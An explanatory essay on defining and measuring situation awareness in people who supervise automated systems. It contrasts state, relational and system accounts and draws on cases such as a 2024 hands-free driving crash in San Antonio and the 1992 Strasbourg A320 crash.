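# Defining and Measuring Situation Awareness in People Who Work with Automated Systems

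## What situation awareness is and why automation makes it harder to judge

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term situation awareness (SA) for how well a person keeps up with what is going on in a changing task. Pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and power-plant control room staff all need it. Researchers agree on that much, but they have argued since the late 1980s over what SA consists of and how to measure it. Automation has made the argument matter more, because an assessor has very little evidence for judging the SA of a person who only watches a machine work.

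For example, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 miles per hour on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, was steering and controlling the speed. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over if the system missed something. A Honda was stopped in the same lane, on a straight and well-lit stretch. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that the Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

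A camera on the steering column recorded where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds before the crash. He spent four of those seconds looking at the console screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. He looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The monitoring software still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its distraction timer. It had alerted him to look back at the road 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds without a break. He told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford's staff that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Seconds before the crash, a woman driving a car without cruise control had come up behind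 the same Honda and changed lanes around it.

It is hard to judge how aware this driver was. He said he was paying attention, and the camera system rated him attentive for the last five seconds. The two earlier alerts and the record of his glances suggest otherwise, but what he knew has to be inferred from where he was looking. The crash also suggests inattention, but it is a poor measure of awareness. It comes too late to help anyone, and it does not separate a driver who never noticed the Honda from one who noticed it and expected the car to brake. For most of those 12 seconds, the two would have behaved identically. The other motorist's lane change is evidence that a driver could avoid the Honda, but she is one person, and nobody knows how she would have done with BlueCruise on.

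### From fighter cockpits to research

*Situation Awareness*, a 1994 report for the US Air Force by Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues, traces the idea of situation awareness (SA) to pilots, who had it before researchers did. The early definitions it collects reflect that origin. One, from a 1986 study of how F-15 and F-16 crews identify other aircraft, defines SA as the ability to envision where friendly and enemy forces are and where they will shortly be. The phrase was rare in print until 1988, when Mica Endsley and David Woods published early papers on it, and its use then rose steeply, according to *State-of-Science*, a 2017 review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues.

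In July 1991 the Air Force Chief of Staff, General Merrill McPeak, sent out a memo that began "Just what do we mean by 'situation awareness?'" and added, in brackets, "I know it when I see it." He asked whether anyone could measure it objectively, whether pilots could learn it, and when in their training to test for it. The laboratory team that took up his questions soon found too many definitions, and one member, Cynthia Dominguez, listed fifteen of them side by side.

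By then the term had spread well beyond air combat. A conference in Orlando in February 1993 had sessions on air traffic control, weather services, space shuttle launches and emergency management. The editors of its proceedings, Gilson, Garland and Koonce, in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), remarked that SA seemed to mean something different to almost everyone. One speaker, the psychologist Richard Pew, called it the buzzword of the nineties and gave a reason for the fashion: engineers were putting extensive automation into cockpits and control rooms, and people alleged that automation was taking SA away. (AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is a different subject.)

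### From doing the task to supervising it

The situation Pew worried about is now common at work. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, 2025) describes drivers, pilots and firefighters moving from performing one task to monitoring one or more automated ones. Engineers call this a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but writers use "on the loop" for two different jobs. Smith applies it to drivers who must be ready to take control at any moment. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), from the US National Academies, reserves it for work so fast or so voluminous that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens, though the person may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. An assessor would expect different things of the two operators. The Ford driver had the more demanding job, because he was supposed to catch every hazard the car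 missed.

When people supervise a system instead of operating it by hand, observers lose much of the evidence they could use to judge awareness. A driver who steers by hand constantly makes small corrections, and an observer can infer a good deal from them. Ford sells a drowsiness detector that measures variability in steering, so it works only while the driver is steering. Some other carmakers used to infer engagement from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and the NTSB pressed six of them to find something better. Hands-free driving removes that signal too, leaving mostly the direction of the eyes and head. After a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, investigators tested how reliable that evidence is by having a man in the same model of car look at a phone he held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windshield every time.

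Under the industry's definition of partial automation, the driver does less but is still responsible for everything the car fails to notice. The NTSB cites decades of research, from several industries, showing that people are poor at sustaining attention to a machine that is nearly always right. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a task because automation has been doing it, and study the effect by making automation fail on purpose. People who supervise a mix of ground and air vehicles from a remote control centre face the same risk. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) is about these supervisors, who are still needed for situations that the vehicles cannot handle.

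Supervising an AI system can add a problem of volume. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, describe security staff who review an AI system's step-by-step justifications for flagging unusual network activity. The justifications arrive faster than any operator can process them. The log records the operator's approvals and rejections, but an approval looks the same whether or not the operator followed the reasoning.

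### Ground truth, workload and two kinds of model

The term *ground truth* comes up in nearly every assessment of situation awareness. It means the actual state of the task, against which an assessor scores an operator's answers. Ground truth seems easy to establish in a simulator, because the computer stores every altitude and speed.

Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, gave the Orlando conference an example of why judging situation awareness is less simple than it seems. A three-engined airliner had just reached 41,000 feet when it lost an engine, and the crew told the controller that they needed to come down to 24,000. The controller had other traffic at 35,000 feet, cleared them to 37,000, and kept refusing anything lower. Hitchcock argued that if both sides had been asked at that moment where the airliner was, their answers would have matched. They disagreed about what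 it could do, because the controller had heard that this type could "fly all day" on two engines, while the crew knew that it could not stay at that height. Comparing their answers with a ground truth made up only of positions would not have revealed this disagreement.

Stanton and colleagues raise a separate difficulty. Experts tend to have less detailed mental pictures of a situation than novices do, so an operator may score poorly against a full list of facts and still perform very well. This is a good reason to score operators on what they need to know, rather than to stop scoring them.

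*Workload* is how much of an operator's mental capacity the task takes up. It is related to SA because finding out what is going on also takes mental capacity and, as Pew pointed out, competes with everything else the operator has to do. SA can suffer when workload is either too high or too low. An overloaded controller may lose track of an aircraft, and a driver with almost nothing to do may turn their attention to the navigation screen.

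A *mental model* is lasting knowledge of how a system works, and a *situation model* is the current picture of what is happening. The National Academies describe the situation model as something people keep updating against the background of a more stable mental model. The Ford shows why an assessor needs to keep them apart. Above 65 miles per hour, its cruise control by design does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this so that the car would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges. That rule belongs in the driver's mental model. "There is a Honda ahead and it is not moving" belongs in the situation model. A driver needs both to conclude that nobody else is going to brake, and the owner's manual did not state the rule. (In this case the NTSB concluded that the driver did understand the system's limits, and it put the crash down to distraction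 and overreliance.)

### Three accounts of what SA is

Researchers have given three main answers to the question of where SA is.

On the *state account*, SA is the knowledge an operator holds at a given moment. Endsley divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them and projecting their future states. The assessor elicits that knowledge, usually by asking questions, and compares it with the ground truth.

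On the *relational account*, SA is the fit between how an operator perceives and acts and what the task environment offers and demands. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock, for instance, describe a loop in which the environment informs a person, the person's knowledge directs action, and the action samples or changes the environment. Assessors therefore study how operators act in the task environment, because a quiz about their knowledge captures only part of SA.

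On the *system account*, SA is spread across people, displays and machines, and is a property of the system as a whole. Stanton and colleagues give the example of Air France flight 447, where ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected because it lacked a reading, and the crew did not know why it had disconnected. The assessor traces the information to find out which part of the system had it and where it failed to reach the part that needed it.

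An assessor would collect different evidence from the same 12 seconds in San Antonio depending on which account they held. Under the state account, they would want to know whether the driver could have said that a car had stopped in his lane. Under the relational account, the record of his glances is already close to a measurement, because what matters is whether he looked at the road often enough for his speed. Under the system account, they would also examine the car. In the last five seconds, its collision-avoidance system registered no hazard and its camera system registered no distraction, so neither warned the driver.

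Smaller differences in wording matter too. Dominguez warned that different definitions may lead to different study designs and measures. Her Air Force colleagues' working definition of SA, for example, included the ability to "execute tasks" based on what the pilot perceives, while Endsley's stops at projection. A pilot who sees an attack coming, understands it, and then botches the turn has poor SA under the Air Force definition, but good SA and poor execution under Endsley's. Flying performance is therefore a fair measure of SA under the Air Force definition, but under Endsley's it would misrepresent this pilot's SA. Vidulich and colleagues included execution deliberately, granting that a person could be aware of everything and still be unable to act on it.

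### The order of an assessment

An assessor who starts with a questionnaire or an eye tracker has already taken a side in this dispute, probably without noticing. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Choose an account of SA and write down the definition that goes with it.
2. Mark off the situation, and list the operator's *SA requirements*: the information, interpretations and predictions that each goal calls for.
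3. Settle the ground truth, including what the automation is doing and what it will do next.
4. Pick a measure that fits the definition, and run it.
5. Check what the scores are worth, which means asking whether the measure picks up differences that ought to be there and whether it predicts performance.
6. Reach a verdict on this operator, with this system, under these conditions.

The second and third steps draw heavily on Pew, who argued that there is no standard for judging anyone without a statement of what the situation requires. In Gilson and colleagues' volume, he proposed comparing ideal, obtainable and actual SA. *Ideal* SA is everything that experts, working at leisure or after the fact, would say the operator needed. *Obtainable* SA is the part of ideal SA that a person with ordinary mental limits and well-designed displays could have acquired. *Actual* SA is what the operator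 had, which an assessor can only infer from measurement or observation. Pew thought it unfair to hold people to a standard they could not practically reach.

In San Antonio, ideal SA might include the fact that the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit and was unlikely to move his car. No one approaching from behind could have known that. Obtainable SA included a stationary car in the lane ahead, under street lights. If the approaching driver's first statement is right, actual SA was limited to "a black thing". The driver may not be to blame for the whole gap between obtainable and actual SA, because Pew's obtainable standard assumes a well-designed system, and this car's monitoring system counted a glance of a fifth of a second as looking at the road.

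## Defining awareness as knowledge in the operator's head

Endsley set out the best-known version of the state account in full in 1995. Its three levels are perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2), and projection into the near future (Level 3). The definition includes only elements "within a volume of time and space". For example, a pilot on approach needs to know about the ridge under the flight path but can ignore one in the next country.

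### One descent through the three levels

Suppose a pilot is watching the autopilot fly an early Airbus A320 down towards a runway. One knob sets the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The window beside it shows an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Labels tell the pilot which mode is on. The approach calls for 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot is in vertical speed mode with -33 in the window. The aircraft is 5,000 feet above flat ground and moving over it at 150 knots.

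At Level 1, the pilot reads the mode label, the number and the height. At Level 2, the pilot works out what they mean. At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet a minute, so on a 3.3° slope it should descend about 880 feet in that minute (15,200 × tan 3.3°). This one is descending 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. At Level 3, the pilot realises that the aircraft will reach the ground in about 90 seconds, some ten nautical miles short of the runway.

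A crew may have made this mistake near Strasbourg in January 1992, when an A320 descended at about 3,300 feet per minute into a ridge and 87 people died. French investigators could not determine the cause with certainty, but they thought confusion between the two modes was among the most likely explanations.

The main practical attraction of the state account is that an assessor can turn a case like this into questions with right answers:

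| Level | Question | Right answer | A telling wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which descent mode is on? | Vertical speed | "Angle": the pilot misread the label or never looked |
| 2. Comprehension | How does the descent compare with the plan? | Nearly four times too fast | "As planned": the pilot took -33 for 3.3 degrees |
| 3. Projection | How high will the aircraft be in a minute if nobody intervenes? | About 1,700 feet above the ground | "About 4,100 feet": the pilot expects the planned slope |

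In the simplest scoring method, the assessor sets a tolerance beforehand (say, 300 feet for a height), counts the answers within it, and divides by the number of questions. Separate scores for each level are useful because errors at different levels call for different fixes. A pilot who answers "vertical speed" and then "as planned" has read the label but not understood what it implies, and may need training. If many pilots get the mode wrong, the problem is more likely to be the display. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds in four digits.

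Flight examiners have used the same idea without a simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2011 test standards required a candidate to be able to describe the current situation to the examiner at any time during the flight, including the weather, terrain, traffic and fuel.

The answer key needs care because, as Hitchcock argued in Gilson and colleagues' volume, the experimenter's picture of a situation should not be treated as the objective one. His example was altitude, which can mean height above the ground or above sea level. In mountains the two may differ by thousands of feet, and a pilot who gives one when the key contains the other will lose marks for a correct answer.

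Projection is harder to score. The aircraft will be at 1,700 feet in a minute only if nobody intervenes, and a pilot who is about to pull up could correctly give a different figure. The question therefore has to specify that nobody intervenes. In a simulator, the assessor can find the answer by running a copy of the flight with the controls untouched. In traffic, the outcome depends on what other drivers decide, so there may be no single right projection to score against. Christopher Wickens strongly endorses the usefulness of situation awareness as a concept in his 2015 commentary, and he singles out Level 3, projection, as both important and difficult.

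### Knowing, finding out and acting

People use "situation awareness" both for the process of keeping up with events and for the knowledge that results. Some researchers whom Hitchcock cites in Gilson and colleagues' volume urged others to distinguish the two. Endsley reserves the term for the knowledge and calls the process *situation assessment*. The pilot's act of looking from the mode label to the number in the window is assessment, and the belief that the aircraft is descending at 3,300 feet per minute is SA. Each can occur without the other. The pilot may look at the label while thinking about something else, or a colleague may call out "vertical speed" and supply the knowledge without the pilot scanning anything.

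Endsley's model also explains why operators fall short of the full answer key. Attention is limited, so a pilot who is busy lining up with the runway may not check the descent mode. Working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment, limits how many readings a novice can combine. Good mental models ease both limits. A pilot who knows the autopilot well knows which label to check and sees at once what -33 means beside it. The pilot can also assume that an unchecked value is the usual one, which saves effort but is dangerous when the value is unusual.

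An operator's goals determine which facts matter. A pilot who is trying to land watches the approach displays, but a sudden alarm can change the goal to climbing. Endsley therefore describes attention as alternating between what the person is looking for and what the environment forces them to notice.

She excludes both decisions and execution from SA, although SA affects both. A pilot may therefore know none of the answers in the table and still land safely because the autopilot happened to be in the right mode. Such cases are common when people supervise reliable machines, so a safe landing is poor evidence that the supervisor knew what was going on. This is the best reason for distinguishing SA from performance.

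### A label for many processes

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots lose track of what their flight computers are doing, complained in 1991 that researchers were using the phrase "situation awareness" without agreeing on its meaning. In 1995 they called SA "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". The definitions Hitchcock collected partly support their complaint. Some of his colleagues took SA to be a kind of knowledge, others a skill, and one called it a "sixth sense".

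If Sarter and Woods are right, "the pilot lost SA" labels a failure without explaining it. The pilot may not have looked, may have misread what they saw, or may have misunderstood how the autopilot works. Endsley's taxonomy of errors makes these distinctions, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies it to reports of critical incidents. In the taxonomy, perception errors occur when data is unavailable or hard to detect, or when the person fails to monitor it, misperceives it, or forgets it. Comprehension errors come from a missing mental model, a wrong one, or over-reliance on default values. A pilot who assumes that -33 is an angle because they usually fly angles is over-relying on a default value.

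Their criticism therefore weakens the case for a single overall SA score, which can be the same for two operators with quite different problems. It applies much less to a set of separate answers. The finding that nine of twenty pilots did not know the descent mode is definite, whatever "situation awareness" turns out to be.

### Was SA lost because the operator erred?

The psychologist John Flach made a more fundamental objection. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), he distinguished between using a concept to describe a phenomenon and using it to name the cause. SA is useful as a description of how well a pilot is keeping up, but treating it as a cause can lead to circular reasoning. An investigator may say that a crew flew into a ridge because they had lost SA, when the only evidence that they had lost SA is that they flew into the ridge.

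Flach took the point further in a conference paper later that year, published in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). He compared SA, used in this way, to caloric, the substance that physicists once believed travelled from hot objects to cold ones. Caloric seemed to explain differences in temperature but was only another name for them. Scientists kept the calorie as a unit of measurement after they abandoned the theory, so Flach's comparison allows for SA to be measured even if it causes nothing.

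*Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps by Hartel, Smith and Prince, who found that lack of SA was the leading causal factor. This finding is informative only if the reviewers had evidence, apart from the mishaps themselves, of what the crews knew. Charles Billings, a physician and aviation safety researcher who gave a commentary on the Daytona Beach conference, had heard similar claims there and said that deficient SA "doesn't 'cause' anything". He suggested other possible causes, such as diverted attention, faulty spatial perception, or too little time to acquire the data.

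An assessor can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring SA before the outcome is known. They pause the simulator while the A320 still has 5,000 feet of altitude left, ask the pilots which mode is on, and then let the flight continue. Endsley's own technique, SAGAT, works this way. The assessor can then test whether pilots who do not know the mode are slower to pull up. Pew's standard for judging an operator also helps, because experts decide what a crew should and could have known without looking at how the crew performed.

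None of this is available after a fatal crash. Both pilots died near Strasbourg, and nobody had questioned them during the descent. Investigators can still avoid circular reasoning if they have other evidence. In 2006 a regional jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. US investigators concluded that the crew had lost "positional awareness" and attributed this partly to off-topic conversation during the taxi. The cockpit recorder had captured the conversation, so at least that part of the explanation rested on evidence other than the crash itself.

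Billings's rule is a little too strict. If a pilot falsely believes that the aircraft is on a 3.3-degree slope, that belief helps explain why they do not pull up, and an assessor could have discovered it by asking. Once the belief is known, "low SA" adds nothing to the explanation. On this reading, the total score cannot be a cause, although the specific beliefs revealed by the answers can be.

### The folk-model dispute

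Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the attack to a family of concepts they call folk models. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to relax their guard when automation works well. They argue that these concepts have three faults. Researchers who use them replace one label with another instead of breaking a large construct into specifics they can measure. No observation could show a folk model to be false. People also readily apply folk models to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted the field to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

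In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a reply defending SA, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure these constructs, distinguish them from one another and from performance, and use them to predict how well operators will perform. They said that SA in particular has a ground truth, so an assessor can check its accuracy.

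The size of the literature is the weaker part of this reply, because every study that uses a test of SA will produce SA scores, whether or not the concept is valid. Flach had already made this complaint about workload research, doubting that its huge amount of data had brought a matching gain in understanding. Prediction is a much better defence. For example, researchers can predict that pilots will answer fewer SA test questions correctly when the autopilot does more of the flying, and will then take longer to notice that it has failed. An experiment could refute either half of this prediction, so the concept is falsifiable when used this way, but not when somebody applies it after the event, without measurement, to whoever was at the controls.

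Independent measurement does little to prevent overgeneralisation. A simulator score indicates what one pilot knew at a few moments on one flight. It cannot justify treating "good SA" as a trait of careful people, or its absence as negligence.

The critics' remedy of assessing performance instead of inferring states of mind works less well with automation, because there may be little performance to assess. A pilot watching an autopilot does very little, as did the Ford driver in San Antonio for most of his 12 seconds. An assessor can still count how often a supervisor checks the mode, but two supervisors with identical checking habits may draw different conclusions from what they see.

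The critics also disagree about what to do instead. Dekker and Hollnagel want to split the construct into smaller parts. Flach thought that researchers were already wasting their energy on breaking it into ever smaller pieces, and that reducing SA to a single stage of information processing would be "a major blunder". He wanted to study people and their surroundings together.

### Endsley's answers in 2015

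Endsley reviewed years of criticism in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) and attributed it to misunderstandings of her model. Wickens agreed with her list of fallacies.

One of them is that the levels are linear, so that a person must finish perceiving before starting to understand. IEEE's explainer *Situational Awareness* still describes each level as depending on those below it. Endsley replies that the levels are ascending degrees of awareness, and that people do not have to reach them in order. For example, a pilot who senses that the descent is too steep may then look for the mode label, so that understanding directs perception. Experts also fill gaps in what they have perceived with defaults from their mental models. An assessor should therefore ask the Level 2 questions whether or not the pilot gets Level 1 right, and should not treat a right answer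 at Level 2 as a lucky guess merely because the pilot got Level 1 wrong.

Critics also called the model static. Endsley answers that it includes a "dynamic feedback loop for gathering information and acting on the environment". That is a fair description of the model, but a score still measures awareness at only one moment. The A320 falls another thousand feet every 18 seconds, so a perfect answer about its height is soon badly wrong. Asking repeatedly helps, but the answers do not show how the pilot got from one state of knowledge to the next.

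Endsley argues that experienced operators rely on long-term memory as well as working memory for SA. Placing all of SA in working memory is another misreading, and would make SA very small and brief. In her early experiments, pilots could still answer questions accurately five or six minutes after the simulator stopped, much longer than unrehearsed information lasts in working memory. Wickens links the role of working memory to how fast the information changes. An altitude that changes every second must be tracked continually, while the choice of runway may stay the same for the whole approach.

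These answers convincingly correct misreadings of the model. They do not address Flach's point about causes or Sarter and Woods's point about labels, because those objections are mostly about how investigators and researchers use the term.

### Skill that people cannot report

Experienced people do many things they cannot describe. A driver on a familiar road can stop at a red light and a minute later be unable to say whether there was one. Endsley accepts that well-practised behaviour can involve very little awareness, but she thinks people acting this way perform well when everything is routine and respond poorly when something new happens. This is important for supervisors because the machine handles routine work and they have to deal with unexpected events.

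Some of the difficulty comes from asking the wrong question, or asking it too late. Endsley's paper in Garland and Endsley's volume cites a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. But a pilot who is asked which descent mode is on does not have to explain anything, and people can be right about what they know without knowing how they came to know it. The driver, too, might have answered correctly if asked while the light was still red.

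Leo Gugerty looked for hidden knowledge in driving-simulator experiments published in 1997. He compared how well drivers recalled the positions of surrounding cars with how well they detected and avoided hazards. Drivers who recalled more also tended to drive better, and he found little sign of knowledge that showed up only in their driving. This is encouraging for researchers who measure awareness by asking questions, but the position of a car is easy to report. A nurse who feels that a patient is getting worse, or an engineer who thinks that a pump sounds wrong, may act correctly before being able to answer questions about the problem.

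Such cases arise from the definition of SA, so better measurement cannot settle them. If SA covers only what operators can report, a nurse who would have acted in time can score as unaware. If it also covers knowledge that they cannot report, the assessor has to infer that knowledge from what they do. SA is then no longer separate from performance, which brings back the circularity Flach described: the nurse acted well because of good SA, and the evidence for the good SA is that the nurse acted well. An assessor who scores answers to questions avoids this circularity but misjudges some experts.

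## Defining awareness as a relation between operator and environment

A nurse who acts in time but cannot say why is difficult to account for if SA is defined as reportable knowledge. Supporters of the relational account first ask what the patient's condition demands, and then whether the nurse notices and responds as that condition changes.

Smith and Hancock (1995) define situation awareness (SA) in the title of their paper, *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, which builds on a chapter they had written for Gilson and colleagues' volume. They use *consciousness* to mean the part of a person's knowledge-generating behaviour that the person can deliberately control. *Externally directed* excludes introspection, so an air traffic controller's thoughts about her own tiredness are not part of her SA. *Adaptive* means that her goals, beliefs and knowledge fit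 what her surroundings offer, and continue to fit as the traffic changes.

Smith and Hancock place SA in the perception-action cycle, a loop that the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976. Suppose the controller sees on her radar screen that two aircraft are converging, and now knows that they are at the same height and that one is catching up with the other. That knowledge directs her next action. She may check the faster aircraft's route or tell its pilot to turn. A turn changes the traffic, the radar shows her whether the gap has stopped shrinking, and the loop starts again. Because the loop includes both knowledge and process, Smith and Hancock regard the argument over which one is SA as artificial.

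Controllers call their current understanding of the traffic "the picture", and experienced controllers often notice when they are losing it. In Gilson and colleagues' volume, Smith and Hancock take this as support for their view that SA is what builds and checks the picture, because the picture cannot check itself. A defender of the state account could reply that knowing you have lost track is just more knowledge. On either view, an assessor could measure this awareness by asking controllers how sure they are of each answer. This would help to distinguish between two controllers who get the same six questions wrong when one knows she is lost and can ask for help, while the other will carry on.

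### A standard set by the task

Grading SA requires a standard. Smith and Hancock call theirs a normative arbiter, or *arbiter of performance*. It consists of the goals and criteria that the task environment sets for whoever does the job, such as the minimum distance an air traffic controller must keep between aircraft.

Without an arbiter, they argue, nobody could have poor SA. If people could pick their goals to suit whatever they were looking at, everything they noticed would be what they needed to notice. The Ford driver in San Antonio may have been well aware of the directions to a charging station, but that did not give him good SA, because his job at that moment was to watch the road. An employer can set the standard, but people can also hold themselves to a goal they set earlier.

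Under this strict definition, people who are awake and attentive but have no task goal do not have SA, and neither do skilled controllers who are not currently trying to do the job. Smith and Hancock say that without an external standard, SA is reduced to "mere passive observation". Supervisors of automated systems mostly observe, so the definition is most sensibly read as including them if they are looking for something in particular, such as a sign that the automation is about to fail, and are ready to act on it.

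The standard can also be bad. Ford's monitoring software in effect set a standard for looking at the road that very brief glances met. A driver could adapt to it perfectly and still hit a stationary car. An assessor therefore has to check the standard against the hazards before grading anyone.

### The risk space

Like linguists, Smith and Hancock distinguish performance, which is what a person does in a particular situation, from competence, which stays constant across situations. A speaker, for example, uses the same grammar to produce sentences nobody has said before. Smith and Hancock treat SA as a matter of competence and propose a diagram, the *risk space*, to describe what stays constant in air traffic control.

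The simplest version of the diagram has two axes, the separation between two aircraft and their relative velocity. At any instant, the pair is one point on the diagram. Thresholds divide the diagram into regions, each with exactly one course of action. Where separation is large and relative velocity is low, the aircraft proceed. At the opposite corner, a collision is imminent and the pilots must take evasive action. The controller issues instructions in the "alert" region between the two. Smith and Hancock admit that this middle region is "vastly over-simplified".

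Suppose two aircraft at the same height are on straight, converging paths and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If they are *d* miles apart and closing at *v* miles a minute, they will reach the limit in (*d* − 5) ÷ *v* minutes. Suppose also that the controller should act once fewer than five minutes remain.

| Pair | Separation (nautical miles) | Closing speed (miles a minute) | Time to the 5-mile limit | Region |
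|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 1.9 minutes | Alert |
| B | 20 | 2 | 7.5 minutes | Proceed |
| C | 40 | 14 | 2.5 minutes | Alert |
| D | 10 | 0.5 | 10 minutes | Proceed |

The aircraft in pairs A and B are equally far apart, but only pair A needs an instruction now. The aircraft in pair C are four times as far apart as those in pair D, yet pair C is much more urgent. A controller who can state all four separations correctly may still not know which pair to deal with first.

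The five-minute rule appears on the diagram as a sloping line, *d* = 5 + 5*v*. Pair B starts on the safe side of it. As the two aircraft close, their point crosses the line after two and a half minutes, when they are 15 miles apart. An observer who follows the point can therefore predict when the controller will need to act. The calculation does not depend on the aircraft's location, so the same diagram can be used for different sectors and days.

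Smith and Hancock offer this diagram as an observer's description of the pattern that a competent controller's behaviour follows. They do not claim that controllers have the diagram in their minds. A full version would need many more dimensions, because height, weather and the pilots' intentions also affect the risk.

Kip Smith and Hancock later worked on a related measure, a formula for collision risk in crowded airspace proposed in *An Index of Dynamic Density* (Smith, Scallen and colleagues, 1998). The formula describes the traffic but not the controller's grasp of it. A display described in Klomp's dissertation at Delft University of Technology comes closer to applying the idea. It shows controllers the routes an aircraft could feasibly take, overlaid with go and no-go areas that follow from the separation rules, so they can see the limits on a new route instead of having to work them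 out.

### Meaning and the limits of a situation

Flach (1995) warns against treating SA as a cause but values the concept because it draws attention to how people and their environment together determine meaning, or what matters. For example, the meaning of twenty miles of separation between aircraft depends on someone having to keep them apart and knowing how fast they are closing.

Flach's chapter in Garland and Endsley's volume uses the example of foxes and rabbits. The numbers of foxes and rabbits depend on each other, so a biologist has to study them as one system. Flach wants researchers to treat operator and situation in the same way, and to look for the limits within which the operator has to work. He distinguishes limits on action from limits on information. For a driver, a wet road limits action because it lengthens the stopping distance, and fog limits information because it reduces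 how far the driver can see. The driver is in danger when the stopping distance is longer than the visible distance, which depends on the car, road, weather and driver together.

One of Flach's models is the "safe field of travel", which the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks described in 1938. It is roughly the area ahead that a car can move through unimpeded. In San Antonio the field in the Ford's lane ended at the back of the Honda, whether or not the driver knew it.

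Twenty years later, in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), Flach contrasted research on the structures of the mind with research that treats the mind as a means of adapting to what situations demand. The second kind is useful to designers because they can change many of a situation's limits. They can move a display or lengthen a warning more easily than they can enlarge an operator's working memory.

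### Knowing where to look

Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, base their theory of SA on the point that people do not need to memorise what they can look up. They argue that operators keep up with a situation by alternating between what they hold in memory and what their displays show. On this view, an operator can have SA either by remembering information or by knowing where to find it.

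*A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, from the CHAAT research centre at California State University, Long Beach, explains that operators keep only a general outline of which objects are around them and where, because processing and storing information internally takes effort. A controller may remember that there is a slow aircraft in the north-east corner of her screen and read its height from the label when she needs it. She will get the height wrong if an assessor blanks the screen before asking for it, but can answer in a second or two if the screen stays on. The situated approach implies that her answer with the screen on is also evidence of SA, and a better guide to how she works.

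The Ford driver knew that he could find out about the road by looking through the windshield, but he had no reason to look at the right moment. The outline of a scene does not guarantee that people will have such a reason. The situated approach therefore also needs the rest of the perception-action cycle, in which what people already know prompts them to look again before the information goes out of date.

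### Objections to the mind as a mirror

In 2015, Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker, who study safety and human error, criticized the assumptions behind the state account. They think it rests on a seventeenth-century picture of the mind, which they associate with Descartes. In this picture, the mind is separate from the world, and good awareness reflects the world accurately. They argue that only someone who accepts this picture can talk about "complete" or "accurate" SA. They point out that the environment enters the diagram of Endsley's model as a single arrow. They also argue that people think with tools, so a researcher who removes an operator's displays and notes also removes some of the operator's thinking.

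These critics also object on ethical grounds that once SA became something a good operator is supposed to have, courts could convict people for losing it. They cite Karl Lilgert, a Canadian ferry officer whose ship ran aground and sank in 2006. They want researchers to study people and their tools as a joint system, so they have much in common with supporters of distributed SA.

The point about tools is sound, but the attack on accuracy goes too far. An assessor can mark "35,000 feet" as wrong without assuming that the mind mirrors the world, and the relational account needs the same sort of facts, since whether a controller acted in time depends on how far apart the aircraft were. A relational definition would not necessarily have helped Lilgert either, because Smith and Hancock's arbiter is also a standard that operators can fail to meet, and a prosecutor could easily quote it. Under the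 relational account, though, the prosecutor would at least have to say what information was available and what the officer had time to do.

### What counts as evidence

Smith and Hancock's article appeared in a 1995 special issue of *Human Factors* on SA. Wiersma (2010), in *Assessing VTS operator Situation awareness*, observes that each theory in that issue came with its own approach to assessment. For the relational account, the evidence comes from comparing the timing of events with what operators sample, when they sample it and what they do.

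Suppose two controllers each handle pair B from the table. The first turns one of the aircraft away after three minutes, when they are 14 miles apart and four and a half minutes from the limit. The second does so after six and a half minutes, when they are one minute from the limit. Neither controller lets the aircraft get too close, so they score equally on an outcome measure. Air traffic organisations commonly use such measures. *Air Navigation Safety Performance A Drive to Move Beyond Compliance Metrics* (2026), from CANSO, the industry's international association, describes how they count losses of separation as a proxy for collision risk. The two controllers differ in their timing, which this count does not record. The first acted half a minute after the pair crossed the five-minute line, and the second acted four minutes after.

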